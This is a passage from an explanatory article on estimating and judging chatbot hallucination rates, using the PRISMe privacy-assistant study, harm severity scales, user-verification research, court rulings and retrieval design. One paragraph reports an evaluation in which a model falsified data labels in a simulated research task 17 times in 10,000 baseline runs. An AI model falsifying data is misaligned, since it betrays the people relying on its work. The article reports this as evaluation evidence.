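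| Wilson | 0.6% to 3.1% | 0% to 1.0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.4% to 3.1% | 0% to 1.0% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.6% to 3.1% | 0% to 1.0% |

The exact method's intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level, but Bowyer and colleagues consider them wider than necessary. For PRISMe, the last three methods give such similar intervals that the choice among them hardly matters.

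The definition of a hallucination affects the rate more than sampling error does. If omissions and generic answers are included, PRISMe's count rises from 5 to 25, and the Wilson interval becomes 4.6% to 9.8%, which does not overlap with the interval for the original count.

### When the count is zero

If an assistant's true hallucination rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean test is:

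upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The upper limit is about 3% after 100 answers with no hallucinations, and 1% after 300. In PRISMe's replay with retrieval, the researchers counted no hallucinations in 196 answers, so the upper limit is about 1.5%.

To support a claim that the hallucination rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 answers with no hallucinations. If one answer contains a hallucination, the test needs about 4,700 answers in total. Evaluators should set the number of answers in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good makes the 0.1% limit unreliable.

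A good assistant can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, it has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 clean answers. An evaluator who expects a rate close to that maximum needs a much larger sample.

The rule of three gives only an upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter formula from the two-sided exact interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025. This raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n*, and the number of answers needed from 3,000 to 3,700. Reports should state which version they use.

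Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem, for example when a new operation has not yet caused a particular complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) traces the warning that zero events do not imply zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It also gives a correction for tests that look for several kinds of event at once. With *M* kinds, a limit that holds for all of them together is ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*.

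Suppose Larkmoor lists 20 kinds of hallucination, such as false refund periods and false delivery charges, and finds none of them in 3,000 answers. It can state that each kind occurs in less than about 0.2% of answers. This is twice the limit for a single kind because the sample is more likely to miss at least one of 20 rare errors than to miss one particular error.

### Answers from the same person

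All these formulas treat the answers as independent, but 22 people asked PRISMe's 368 questions. Someone who often asks the assistant about itself may get several hallucinations, while someone who asks only about a policy's main points may get none. Ten more questions from the same person therefore add less information than one question from each of ten new people.

The usual correction is the design effect:

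design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of answers per person. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two answers to the same person are than two answers to different people. It is 0 if the person makes no difference and 1 if all of a person's answers share the same label.

For PRISMe, *m* is 368/22, or about 16.7. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 15.7 × 0.05, or about 1.8. Dividing 368 by the unrounded design effect gives an effective sample of about 206 independent answers.

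The value of 0.05 is an assumption. Freiberger and colleagues do not report how many hallucinations each participant received, and even if they did, five cases would give only a very rough estimate of ρ. The table shows how other values would change the Wilson interval.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective answers | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 368 | 0.6% to 3.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 206 | 0.4% to 4.1% |
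| 0.10 | 2.6 | 143 | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| 0.20 | 4.1 | 89 | 0.3% to 6.5% |

The real correction is probably somewhat larger for any given ρ, because the formula assumes that everyone asked the same number of questions, but participants asked between 4 and 46.

Answers about the same policy can also resemble each other. Participants spent more than three-quarters of their time on scenarios with six chosen websites. If those sites also received three-quarters of the questions, they received about 46 questions each. With the same ρ of 0.05, the design effect for those answers would be above 3.

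When evaluators have the counts for each person or policy, they can model the clusters directly. Bowyer and colleagues tested this in simulations in which each cluster had its own success rate. The normal formula remained inaccurate in small samples even after the standard correction for clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the stated accuracy at every sample size.

For a fixed number of answers, a test with more people and more policies, and fewer questions for each, will give a narrower interval for the hallucination rate.

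### What the rate means for one user

The rate per answer can be turned into one person's chance of encountering a hallucination. If hallucinations are independent, the chance of at least one in *k* answers is:

1 − (1 − rate)ᵏ

If the rate is 1.36% per answer, someone who asks 17 questions, about the average in the study, has a 21% chance of receiving at least one hallucination. For the participant who asked 46, the chance would have been 47%. The rate is uncertain, and the ends of its Wilson interval give a range of 9% to 42% for someone who asks 17 questions.

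Here too, the answers one person gets may not be independent. If some people get hallucinations more often than others, the average number per person stays the same, but fewer people encounter any, and those who do are more likely to encounter several. In a standard model of such clustering (the beta-binomial), a ρ of 0.05 lowers the chance of at least one hallucination in 17 questions from 21% to about 16%.

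An operator may care more about the total number of answers with hallucinations. If an assistant with PRISMe's rate answers 100,000 questions a month, the best estimate is 1,360 such answers, with an interval of about 580 to 3,140 before allowing for clustering.

### How many answers it takes to show an improvement

Suppose a developer changes the assistant and hopes to halve its hallucination rate, from 1.36% to 0.68%. The developer wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. An approximate formula for the number of answers needed from each version is:

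*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. The formula gives about 3,400 answers per version. Another common approximation, based on the arcsine of the square root of each rate, gives about 3,300. A design effect of 1.8 raises either figure to roughly 6,000.

A test with 368 answers per version would detect the halving only about 15% of the time. Even a fall from five hallucinations to none would be inconclusive, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would still split five hallucinations that unevenly about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.06).

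Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. In the best case, the new version hallucinates only on questions where the old one did, and about 1,200 questions are enough. Usually the new version also makes some new errors, so more questions are needed.

### Errors that cluster in a few kinds of question

A low average can also hide a question that an assistant nearly always gets wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied this with school maths problems. They replaced the names and numbers with blanks, generated about 100,000 versions of each problem and gave them to three fairly small models. To filter out random slips, they ran each version several times and checked whether the most common answer was correct.

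The remaining failures were very unevenly spread. For one combination of model and problem, a single number in one blank accounted for 86% of the failures. The problem gave a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, and the model tended to fail when the ratio contained one cup, because it converted the cup into teaspoons without being asked. A single value also accounted for 82% of the failures in a second combination and 81% in a third.

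The researchers left out combinations with too few failures to analyse, so the pattern may not hold for those. Maths problems also differ from questions about policies. But PRISMe's errors were also somewhat concentrated, since Freiberger and colleagues traced the hallucinations to questions the policy did not answer.

Suppose Larkmoor's assistant invents a false refund deadline every time a customer asks about gift cards, and gift cards come up in one question in 200. If it makes no other errors, its overall hallucination rate is 0.5%, even though its rate on gift card questions is 100%. A random sample of 368 questions would contain about two on gift cards on average, but 16% of such samples would contain none and so would miss the error.

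Kim, Gu and colleagues also show how to search for such cases while still estimating the overall rate. Their software first samples all inputs evenly and records which values occur in the failures. It then samples those values more often, and repeats. To estimate the original rate, it weights each failure by the input's original probability divided by its new one. If Larkmoor raised the share of test questions about gift cards from 0.5% to 20%, each failure on those questions would count as one-fortieth of a failure.

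At best, this method reached the same precision with 1/156 as many model runs as sampling evenly. It also separated models that looked equally good. On one problem, two models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

To use this approach, an operator would write question templates with blanks for the product, the customer's country and the payment method, then systematically vary what fills the blanks. The result describes real use only if the original probabilities assigned to each combination match how often customers ask about it.

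### Other services, languages and models

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error under the conditions tested. For PRISMe, those conditions were GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt, mostly six websites, and 22 people in two German cities. A larger sample under the same conditions would narrow the interval, but it would not make the result more applicable to a small shop's refund terms.

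A change of prompt can greatly affect the observed rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the evaluation group Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the rate for that prompt is below 0.015% with 95% confidence. In 10,000 baseline runs without the explanation, the model falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than ten times that limit.

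The same model can also have very different rates in different products. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, reports that 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. That is 15 times PRISMe's rate with the same family of models. ChatGPT's users asked about all kinds of subjects, its answers were not based on one supplied document, and the definition of an error was different. The comparison does not show which difference matters most, but neither rate would have predicted the other well.

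The evidence on languages comes from a test of general knowledge. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, reports that on a multilingual test of facts the model gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time and replied "unsure" 55.2% of the time. It was therefore wrong on about 27% of the questions it answered. That figure doesn't estimate the error rate for questions about a Polish or Turkish privacy policy that the model has in its prompt, but it is a reason to test each language separately.

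### What the 2026 system cards measure

The system cards that AI companies publish with new models do not provide a more current rate than PRISMe's, because their measurements cover other kinds of questions.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The new model made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. But OpenAI warns that these rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production", because the examples are unusually prone to error. Selecting past failures also tends to exaggerate a later model's improvement. Models choose tokens partly at random, which caused some of the original errors, so even an unchanged model would answer some of the questions correctly on a second attempt.

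OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal hallucination benchmark. The benchmark appears to measure false claims a model makes about its own capabilities, since the page lists it under alignment and separately describes a threefold drop in such claims, which matches the two percentages. If that is what it measures, the rates are relevant to a question such as "What's the worst privacy policy you've read?" but hardly to one about how long PayPal keeps data.

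These figures also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that early versions of the page listed Astra's rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by "a few percentage points" depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the test run. That variation is larger than PRISMe's entire hallucination rate.

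Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the rate. A rate of 4.2% would have a Wilson interval of 2.8% to 6.3% if it came from 500 items, and 3.7% to 4.8% if it came from 5,000.

Readers also can't assume that a newer model will hallucinate less. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that on factual questions without reference material, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. *Behold Mythos!* describes a similar trade-off in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5 ranked first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance.

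These tests of factual recall are most relevant to assistants that answer from memory. If an assistant has the policy in its prompt, the test should measure how it responds to questions the policy doesn't answer. None of these published figures measures that separately, so an operator who wants a current rate has to run a test with its own documents.

### What a low rate does support

Five hallucinations in 368 answers are enough to rule out a high rate, such as one in ten, under the study's conditions, in which GPT-4o answered questions about a policy it had been given. Assuming independent answers, if the true rate had been 5%, fewer than one in 5,000 such samples would have contained five or fewer hallucinations. With a ρ of 0.10, a rate of 5% is still just outside the interval.

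The count also suggests that a developer who fixed only the hallucinations would have left most of the problems in place. Hallucinations made up 5 of the 60 problematic answers, with a Wilson interval of 3.6% to 18.1% if the problems were independent. The evidence that omissions were more common than hallucinations is weaker. If the two were equally common, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 about 14% of the time.

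A low rate from someone else's study can also justify a limited trial, with a plan to check the rate locally. Larkmoor could read 300 randomly chosen answers from its own logs each month. Finding no hallucinations in one month would support a claim that fewer than 1% of answers contain them. Finding none in ten months would lower that figure to 0.1%, provided that the model, the documents and the mix of questions had not changed.

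## Judging whether the errors are harmless

A hallucination rate counts an invented anecdote and an invented refund deadline equally. Freiberger and colleagues described PRISMe's hallucinations as "typically harmless, and easily identifiable", which a rate alone cannot show. Evaluators can test each claim in that description separately.

### The parts of "harmless"

Whether a wrong answer does lasting harm depends on four things:

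- Severity: how bad the result would be if a user believed and acted on the answer.
- Detection: the chance that the user notices the error first.
- Action: the chance that a user who believes the answer acts on it.
- Reversibility: the chance that someone can undo the result.

Suppose Larkmoor's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 1,000 contain hallucinations. In 900 of these the error is trivial, such as a wrong founding year for the shop. The other 100 state a refund period that is too long. If 20% of those customers notice, half of the rest wait too long to return their goods, and Larkmoor makes an exception for three-quarters of the latecomers, the number who lose a refund for good is:

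100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10

This assistant's hallucinations would cause ten customers a month to lose their money, even though 90% of the hallucinations are trivial and it would be fair to call the assistant "typically harmless".

Evaluators should make this calculation separately for each kind of error, because serious errors may be harder to notice than trivial ones. Many people would doubt a chatbot's story about the worst privacy policy it has ever read, but a false refund period looks just like a true one.

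Whether an error can be undone often depends on when the user discovers it. A customer who learns the real refund deadline a week before it passes has lost nothing. But a user who uploads medical records because an assistant wrongly said the site deletes them after a month may never get all the copies removed.

### A four-level severity scale

| Level | Result if the user believes and acts on the answer | Example |
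|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No practical consequence | The assistant describes a bad privacy policy that it has supposedly read. |
| 2. Minor | Wasted time, or a small loss that the user can easily reverse | It sends a user who wants to delete an account to a settings menu that does not exist. |
| 3. Serious | A loss of money, data or a legal right that is hard or impossible to recover | It says that a shop accepts returns for 60 days, when the limit is 30. |
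| 4. Severe | Danger to a person, or loss of control over an important account | It gives a false address for a bank's login page, and a criminal owns that address. |

Raters should assume that the user believes the answer and acts on it, however unlikely that seems. If they lower the harm level because "nobody would fall for that", they count the user's chance of spotting the error twice.

Evaluators should also rate how much each error could harm an ordinary user and the most vulnerable person likely to ask the question, since the two ratings can differ. Harm to other people counts too. If an assistant falsely says that a small shop sells its customers' data, the shop suffers more than the user who goes elsewhere.

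Among PRISMe's published examples, the story about the worst policy is level 1 on this scale. The claim that external auditors check PayPal's anonymisation is level 2 for most people, but level 3 for someone who would otherwise have withheld sensitive data. Recommending a service with weaker data protection could be level 2 for a news site and level 3 for a service that stores health records. The full paper reports that the question "Who are trusted partners?" also led to a hallucination, but does not quote the answer, which might have sent a user to the wrong company with a deletion request.

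### Testing the claim about PRISMe

The researchers judged one of the five hallucinations potentially harmful. The Wilson interval for one in five runs from about 4% to 62%, so the harmful share could be almost negligible or well over half. If half of all such hallucinations were potentially harmful, a sample of five would still contain at most one about 19% of the time. Five cases are therefore too few to show that these hallucinations are "typically" harmless.

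One in 368 is 0.27% of all answers, or about 2,700 per million. The Wilson interval is roughly 500 to 15,000 per million, not adjusted for several answers going to the same person. For an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month, that means about 50 to 1,500 potentially harmful hallucinations.

The study also could not measure whether bad recommendations harmed participants, because the book purchase was hypothetical and nobody could lose money or data by following one. The instructions only asked where participants would be most likely to buy. Freiberger and colleagues state in the full paper that they assessed participants' own reports of their awareness, not changes in behaviour.

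The researchers nevertheless have a reasonable case. Sceptical participants asked for evidence from the policy, which PRISMe could quote on request. The researchers also found that participants easily spotted misunderstood questions and corrected them by asking again. Hallucinations are harder to spot. People can tell when a reply misunderstands their question because they know what they asked, but a user who asks whether PayPal's auditors check its anonymisation doesn't already know the answer, so can't tell from the reply alone whether it is true.

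The interviews give some further support. Six participants saw difficulties in changing their habits, and eight considered other factors at least as important as privacy. Such people may not act on a privacy assistant's answers, right or wrong. But four participants wanted the tool to suggest alternative websites, and the one hallucination the researchers considered potentially harmful was a suggestion of that kind.

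The claim that the errors were "easily identifiable" has less support. The researchers coded 27 passages in the interviews and comments as concerning hallucination risks and other limits of the model. These passages show that participants knew the tool might invent things, but not that they recognised a particular invented statement when they read it.

Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) are more cautious in another paper, *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security*, where they warn that "misguided judgments can have severe consequences" because users' sensitive data is at stake. They add that a model's explanations often resemble human ones, which probably increases trust and becomes a problem when a convincing explanation supports a wrong answer. Most errors could still be harmless, but these risks make the rare exceptions more important.

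### Do users notice, check and rely?

In October 2026 the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) announced a review of experiments on how consumers respond to hallucinated advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that researchers often confuse: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error.

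All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table measure reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Most of the studies therefore can't show whether people who avoided a wrong answer had spotted the error or had ignored the assistant. Blanchard and colleagues also found few studies of assistants that companies offer to their own customers, and few conducted outside the laboratory.

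The review gives little reason to rely on general warnings. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but the measures generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision.

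Links to sources worked better, as did visible inconsistencies in a wrong answer. People relied less on incorrect answers when either was present. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also helped people find errors, so for a privacy assistant, "I often get questions about audits wrong" may be more useful than "I can make mistakes".

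User satisfaction is poor evidence that errors are harmless. In one of the reviewed experiments, people who researched cars with an AI search tool reported a better experience even when their decisions were less accurate. PRISMe scored 88.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is an excellent result, but the score does not show whether participants believed the hallucinations.

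*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied what people did when they could check a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants each got six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer already on the page, and three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

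Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. 82 participants opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. The correctness of an answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. If errors were easy to identify, people should have checked the wrong answers more often.

When the chatbot was wrong, consulting more ordinary websites or more AI tools had no clear effect on participants' accuracy. Across all questions, consulting other AI tools was associated with somewhat higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary websites was not. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. They also did worse when the chatbot was wrong, as did people who felt familiar with the topic.

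The study also varied the chatbot's tone. In half the conditions, the chatbot was warm, opening with "Amazing question!" and adding emojis. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, with other factors held constant, though the estimate is imprecise (about 1.1 to 3.9 times).

These results don't transfer directly to web services. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, which helps explain why searching was of little use. A customer can check a refund period more easily if the shop's terms state it on one page. But the participants were answering paid test questions and had to report what the chatbot had said after each one, so a customer in a hurry may check less than they did.

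People's accounts of how often they check answers are less reliable than a browser record. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. One explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Users who follow this rule will miss plausible errors, and most invented policy terms are plausible. Other participants considered the stakes, which is a better guide because a user can know that a refund is worth £400 without knowing whether the answer is right.

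People commonly check an answer by asking the same model again. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on how they spot hallucinations mentioned some kind of verification. Of these, 70% described comparing the answer with another source and 30% described going back to the same model, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident it was.

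Repeating a question can expose a guess, since a model that invents a retention period may give two years the first time and five the next, but it can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Nor does it supply information missing from the policy in the prompt, such as the names of the auditors. Asking the model which sentence of the policy supports its answer is a better test, but only if the user then looks for that sentence in the policy, because a model can invent quotations too.

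### Measuring detection

An operator can test whether people detect hallucinated answers with a design like the one in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026). The researchers prepared a genuine and a hallucinated answer to each question, so that differences in topic would not affect the comparison. One group of participants judged nine answers of each kind. Other groups also saw two or four refusals among their 18 responses, which makes it possible to test whether occasional refusals change how people judge an assistant's other answers.

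Larkmoor could write a true and a false answer to each of 20 common questions about refunds and accounts, and show each participant one of the two answers to each question. The share of false answers that participants reject measures how often they catch errors. Comparing it with the share of true answers they reject shows whether they can tell true answers from false ones or are just suspicious of everything.

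People will probably catch fewer false answers in real use than in such a test. Half of the test answers are false and participants know that their job is to judge them, whereas a customer wants a refund and may see one false answer in a hundred. A more realistic test would give people a task, such as choosing between two shops, and record whether they open the policy before they decide. The researchers would have to correct every planted error before participants leave.

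### When account advice puts someone in danger

Ordinary account advice can be a level 4 matter for some users. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied advice to people whose partners use phones, shared accounts or tracking devices to control them. They collected questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. They prompted the general-purpose models to prioritise the victim's safety.

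Two researchers rated 268 answers using guidance from support organisations and technical documentation. They classed an answer as unsafe if following it could endanger the victim. The unsafe share ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. On a trial set of 30 answers, the two raters agreed on safety with a kappa of 0.73, which suggests that trained people can judge severity fairly consistently given a clear rule.

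Some of the advice was wrong. All four models recommended VPNs, which hide a user's internet address, in cases where a VPN could not help, such as when spyware was already on the phone. But the most common safety problem was a missing warning. In 88 cases the answer did not warn the victim against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and in 80 it did not mention that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate.

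Changing the password on a shared account is sensible advice for most people, but for someone who lives with an abuser, it can reveal that they are trying to get away. An answer that gives this advice without a warning may be entirely correct, so a count of hallucinations would not include it. An operator who wants to know whether an assistant is harmless has to rate the severity of omissions as well as false statements.

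Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult the advice would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that the experts considered perfect and those with faults. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Still, Aimee received the highest average confidence rating and had the largest share of unsafe answers.

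Participants noticed some dangers. They raised fear of escalation 72 times in their comments, often because they knew how their own partner would react. But they were judging the advice against their own lives, and few people know as much about how a company handles data.

The models are now old, and the researchers didn't ask them follow-up questions, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. The study is better evidence for how severity depends on the user, because newer models don't change that dependence.

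### Documented harm and who answers for it

The Air Canada case shows all four parts of harm in sequence. The customer, Jake Moffatt, had no reason to doubt the chatbot's false rule about bereavement discounts, bought the tickets and could not get the discount afterwards. PYMNTS reports that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled against the airline, even though, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the correct rule was elsewhere on the same website.

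The Moffatt case was level 3 on the severity scale because Moffatt recovered the money only through legal proceedings. The Cursor case was level 2 for most customers, since those who had cancelled could subscribe again after the correction, and much of the harm fell on the company.

In 2025 the security company Netcraft reported that chatbots had given wrong addresses for companies' login pages. An address that leads nowhere wastes a few minutes, but a criminal could register it and build a copy of the real page to steal the user's account. Raters should therefore class wrong login addresses as level 4, even when the address is unused on the day of the test.

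Two German courts considered chatbot statements in 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a case before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm about Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. A consumer organisation sued under the law against misleading commercial practices, alleging that the company's website chatbot falsely called the doctors "specialists in aesthetic medicine". The court prohibited the claims and held the two doctors responsible as managing directors, regardless of the data used to train or ground the chatbot. It also rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

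A consumer organisation brought this case, so a company can face a court order even if no customer has reported a loss. Under the ruling, supplying the model with accurate documents does not by itself excuse a false answer.

The Munich Regional Court ruled against Google over false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected this defence, as Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. According to The Star's *Court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026), the judges found that nothing warned readers that the content might be unreliable, and that Google was liable for reputational damage even though readers could do further research. They ordered the company to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs.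 The ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal.

Google's defence, like the view that PRISMe's errors were easy to identify, relies on users to catch mistakes. The Munich case is also the closest of the three to PRISMe's, because AI Overviews and PRISMe both produce statements about others, whereas Air Canada and Aesthetify used chatbots to represent their own businesses.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because a company that hired people to write the same summaries would be liable for their mistakes. The three rulings point in this direction, but they come from one Canadian tribunal and two German courts. They establish who is responsible for a false statement in those cases, but they don't show how severe or frequent such statements are.

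### Why incidents do not give a rate

A single confirmed case proves that a wrong answer about a company's policy can cost a customer money, but a count of cases doesn't show how often this happens unless we also know how many answers the assistants gave. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations in May 2026. That count could grow because models hallucinate more, because more lawyers use them, or because judges have learned to look for invented citations.

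Reported incidents are also unrepresentative, because someone must notice the error, trace it to the assistant and consider it worth a complaint. Moffatt knew he had been refused a refund and could show what the chatbot had said. A person who gives data to a badly protected site on an assistant's advice may never learn that anything went wrong. Incident reports are therefore more likely to include errors that cause a visible loss than the privacy errors that PRISMe's users might have encountered.

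An operator can better estimate how often hallucinations cause harm by following up those it finds in its own logs. Larkmoor could check whether each customer who received a false refund period returned the goods late, then contact those customers, correct the error and ask what they had believed. Correcting errors quickly will prevent some of the harm, so the operator should record how far each customer had acted on the error before the correction arrived.

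Judging whether the errors are harmless takes many more cases than the PRISMe study had. If Larkmoor followed up five hallucinations and none had caused harm, the harmful share could still be as high as 45%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. To show that the share is below 5%, the shop would need to follow up about 60 hallucinations and find that none had caused harm. At PRISMe's hallucination rate of 1.36%, it would have to read about 4,400 answers to find 60.

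## How retrieval works, followed through a replay of the same questions

After the user study, Freiberger and colleagues rebuilt PRISMe's chat with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and asked the new version the participants' questions. They found no hallucinations in its answers, but it declined to answer 42% of the questions. Each step of RAG can fail differently, and several of these failures appear in the results.

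### Cutting the policy into chunks

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the policy into chunks. Freiberger and colleagues used LlamaIndex, an open-source toolkit, to split it by meaning instead of length. According to LlamaIndex's *Node Parser Modules*, the splitter compares neighbouring sentences and cuts where their meanings differ most, so that each chunk contains related sentences.

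The documentation's example splits the text at the 5% of gaps between sentences where the meaning changes most, so a chunk averages about 20 sentences. At 25 words per sentence, four such chunks would be about 6% of PayPal's policy. Freiberger and colleagues do not report their settings.

Cutting a document into chunks can separate a statement from the words that limit it. If the heading "For California residents" is in one chunk and "We sell your browsing history" is in the next, the second chunk seems to apply to everyone. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) tested two remedies: adding a short description of the surrounding text to each chunk, and processing the whole document before cutting it. Neither fully solved the problem.

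LlamaIndex warns that the splitter recognises sentences mainly in English and that users may have to tune the threshold for cuts. The six websites in the PRISMe study were all German sites or the German versions of international ones, and the paper does not mention any adjustment for German.

### Finding the relevant chunks

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Freiberger and colleagues used Qwen 3 Embedding 4B, which handles many languages. When a user asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector, and the software compares it with those of the chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

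similarity = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| × |*c*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *c* is the chunk's. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A chunk at (4, −2) scores 0.18.

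The new version of PRISMe kept at most four chunks, each with a similarity of at least 0.5. Suppose a customer asks Larkmoor, the invented shop, "How long do you keep my order records?" The search might produce these scores:

| Subject of the chunk | Similarity | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| How long Larkmoor keeps customer data | 0.74 | Kept |
| What an order record contains | 0.66 | Kept |
| How to request deletion | 0.61 | Kept |
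| Records of returns | 0.57 | Kept |
| Longer storage for disputed orders | 0.55 | Dropped: only four places |
| Storage required by tax law | 0.47 | Dropped: below 0.5 |

The model would receive the general five-year period but neither exception, so its answer could be faithful to all four chunks and still mislead a customer with a disputed order.

Answers that are lists are especially likely to be incomplete, because a policy may name third parties or user rights in several places. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* that similarity search retrieves at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than all the chunks a question needs. If a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each of four necessary chunks, it finds all four only 66% of the time. Under PRISMe's limit on retrieved chunks, an answer spread over five chunks could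 never be complete.

A high score also shows only that the chunk and the question are about similar subjects. The question "Who are trusted partners?" would probably match a sentence about sharing data with trusted partners, even if the policy never names them.

A higher minimum score excludes more irrelevant text but also more useful text. The example in LlamaIndex's *Node Postprocessor Modules* uses 0.7, but scores from different embedding models are not directly comparable. Freiberger and colleagues do not explain how they chose 0.5 or report results for other values.

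A follow-up question such as "And for how long?" gives the search little to match unless the software adds the subject from the previous question.

### Answering from the chunks or abstaining

The software puts the chunks in a prompt with the question, the earlier conversation and the user's settings for length and complexity. PRISMe's new prompt told the model to answer "based only on the provided context". If there was no context, the model was to give the stock reply that the policy did not provide enough context for a reliable answer. It could then add advice under the label "General remarks".

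The instruction to abstain, read literally, applied only when the search returned nothing. If the search returned chunks on the right subject without the answer, the model had to infer from the word "only" in its instructions that it should abstain. It sometimes did, as when a participant asked about security measures, the search missed the relevant passage, and the model declined to answer from the chunks it had. The paper does not report how many abstentions followed an empty search.

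The stock reply also presents a failed search as a gap in the policy. In the security example, the policy listed "firewalls, data encryption, and access controls", but a user who believed the reply could conclude that the company had disclosed nothing about security. "I did not find an answer in the passages I searched" would be accurate whether the policy lacked an answer or the search missed it.

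A second search by keyword could help distinguish information that is absent from information the first search missed. The system in *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) lets a model search for explicit combinations of words, and repeated failures give it a clearer sign that the information is absent. In PRISMe's case, a search for "encryption" would have found the passage.

Even when the search succeeds, the model can misread the text or draw a wrong conclusion from it.

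### The results of the replay

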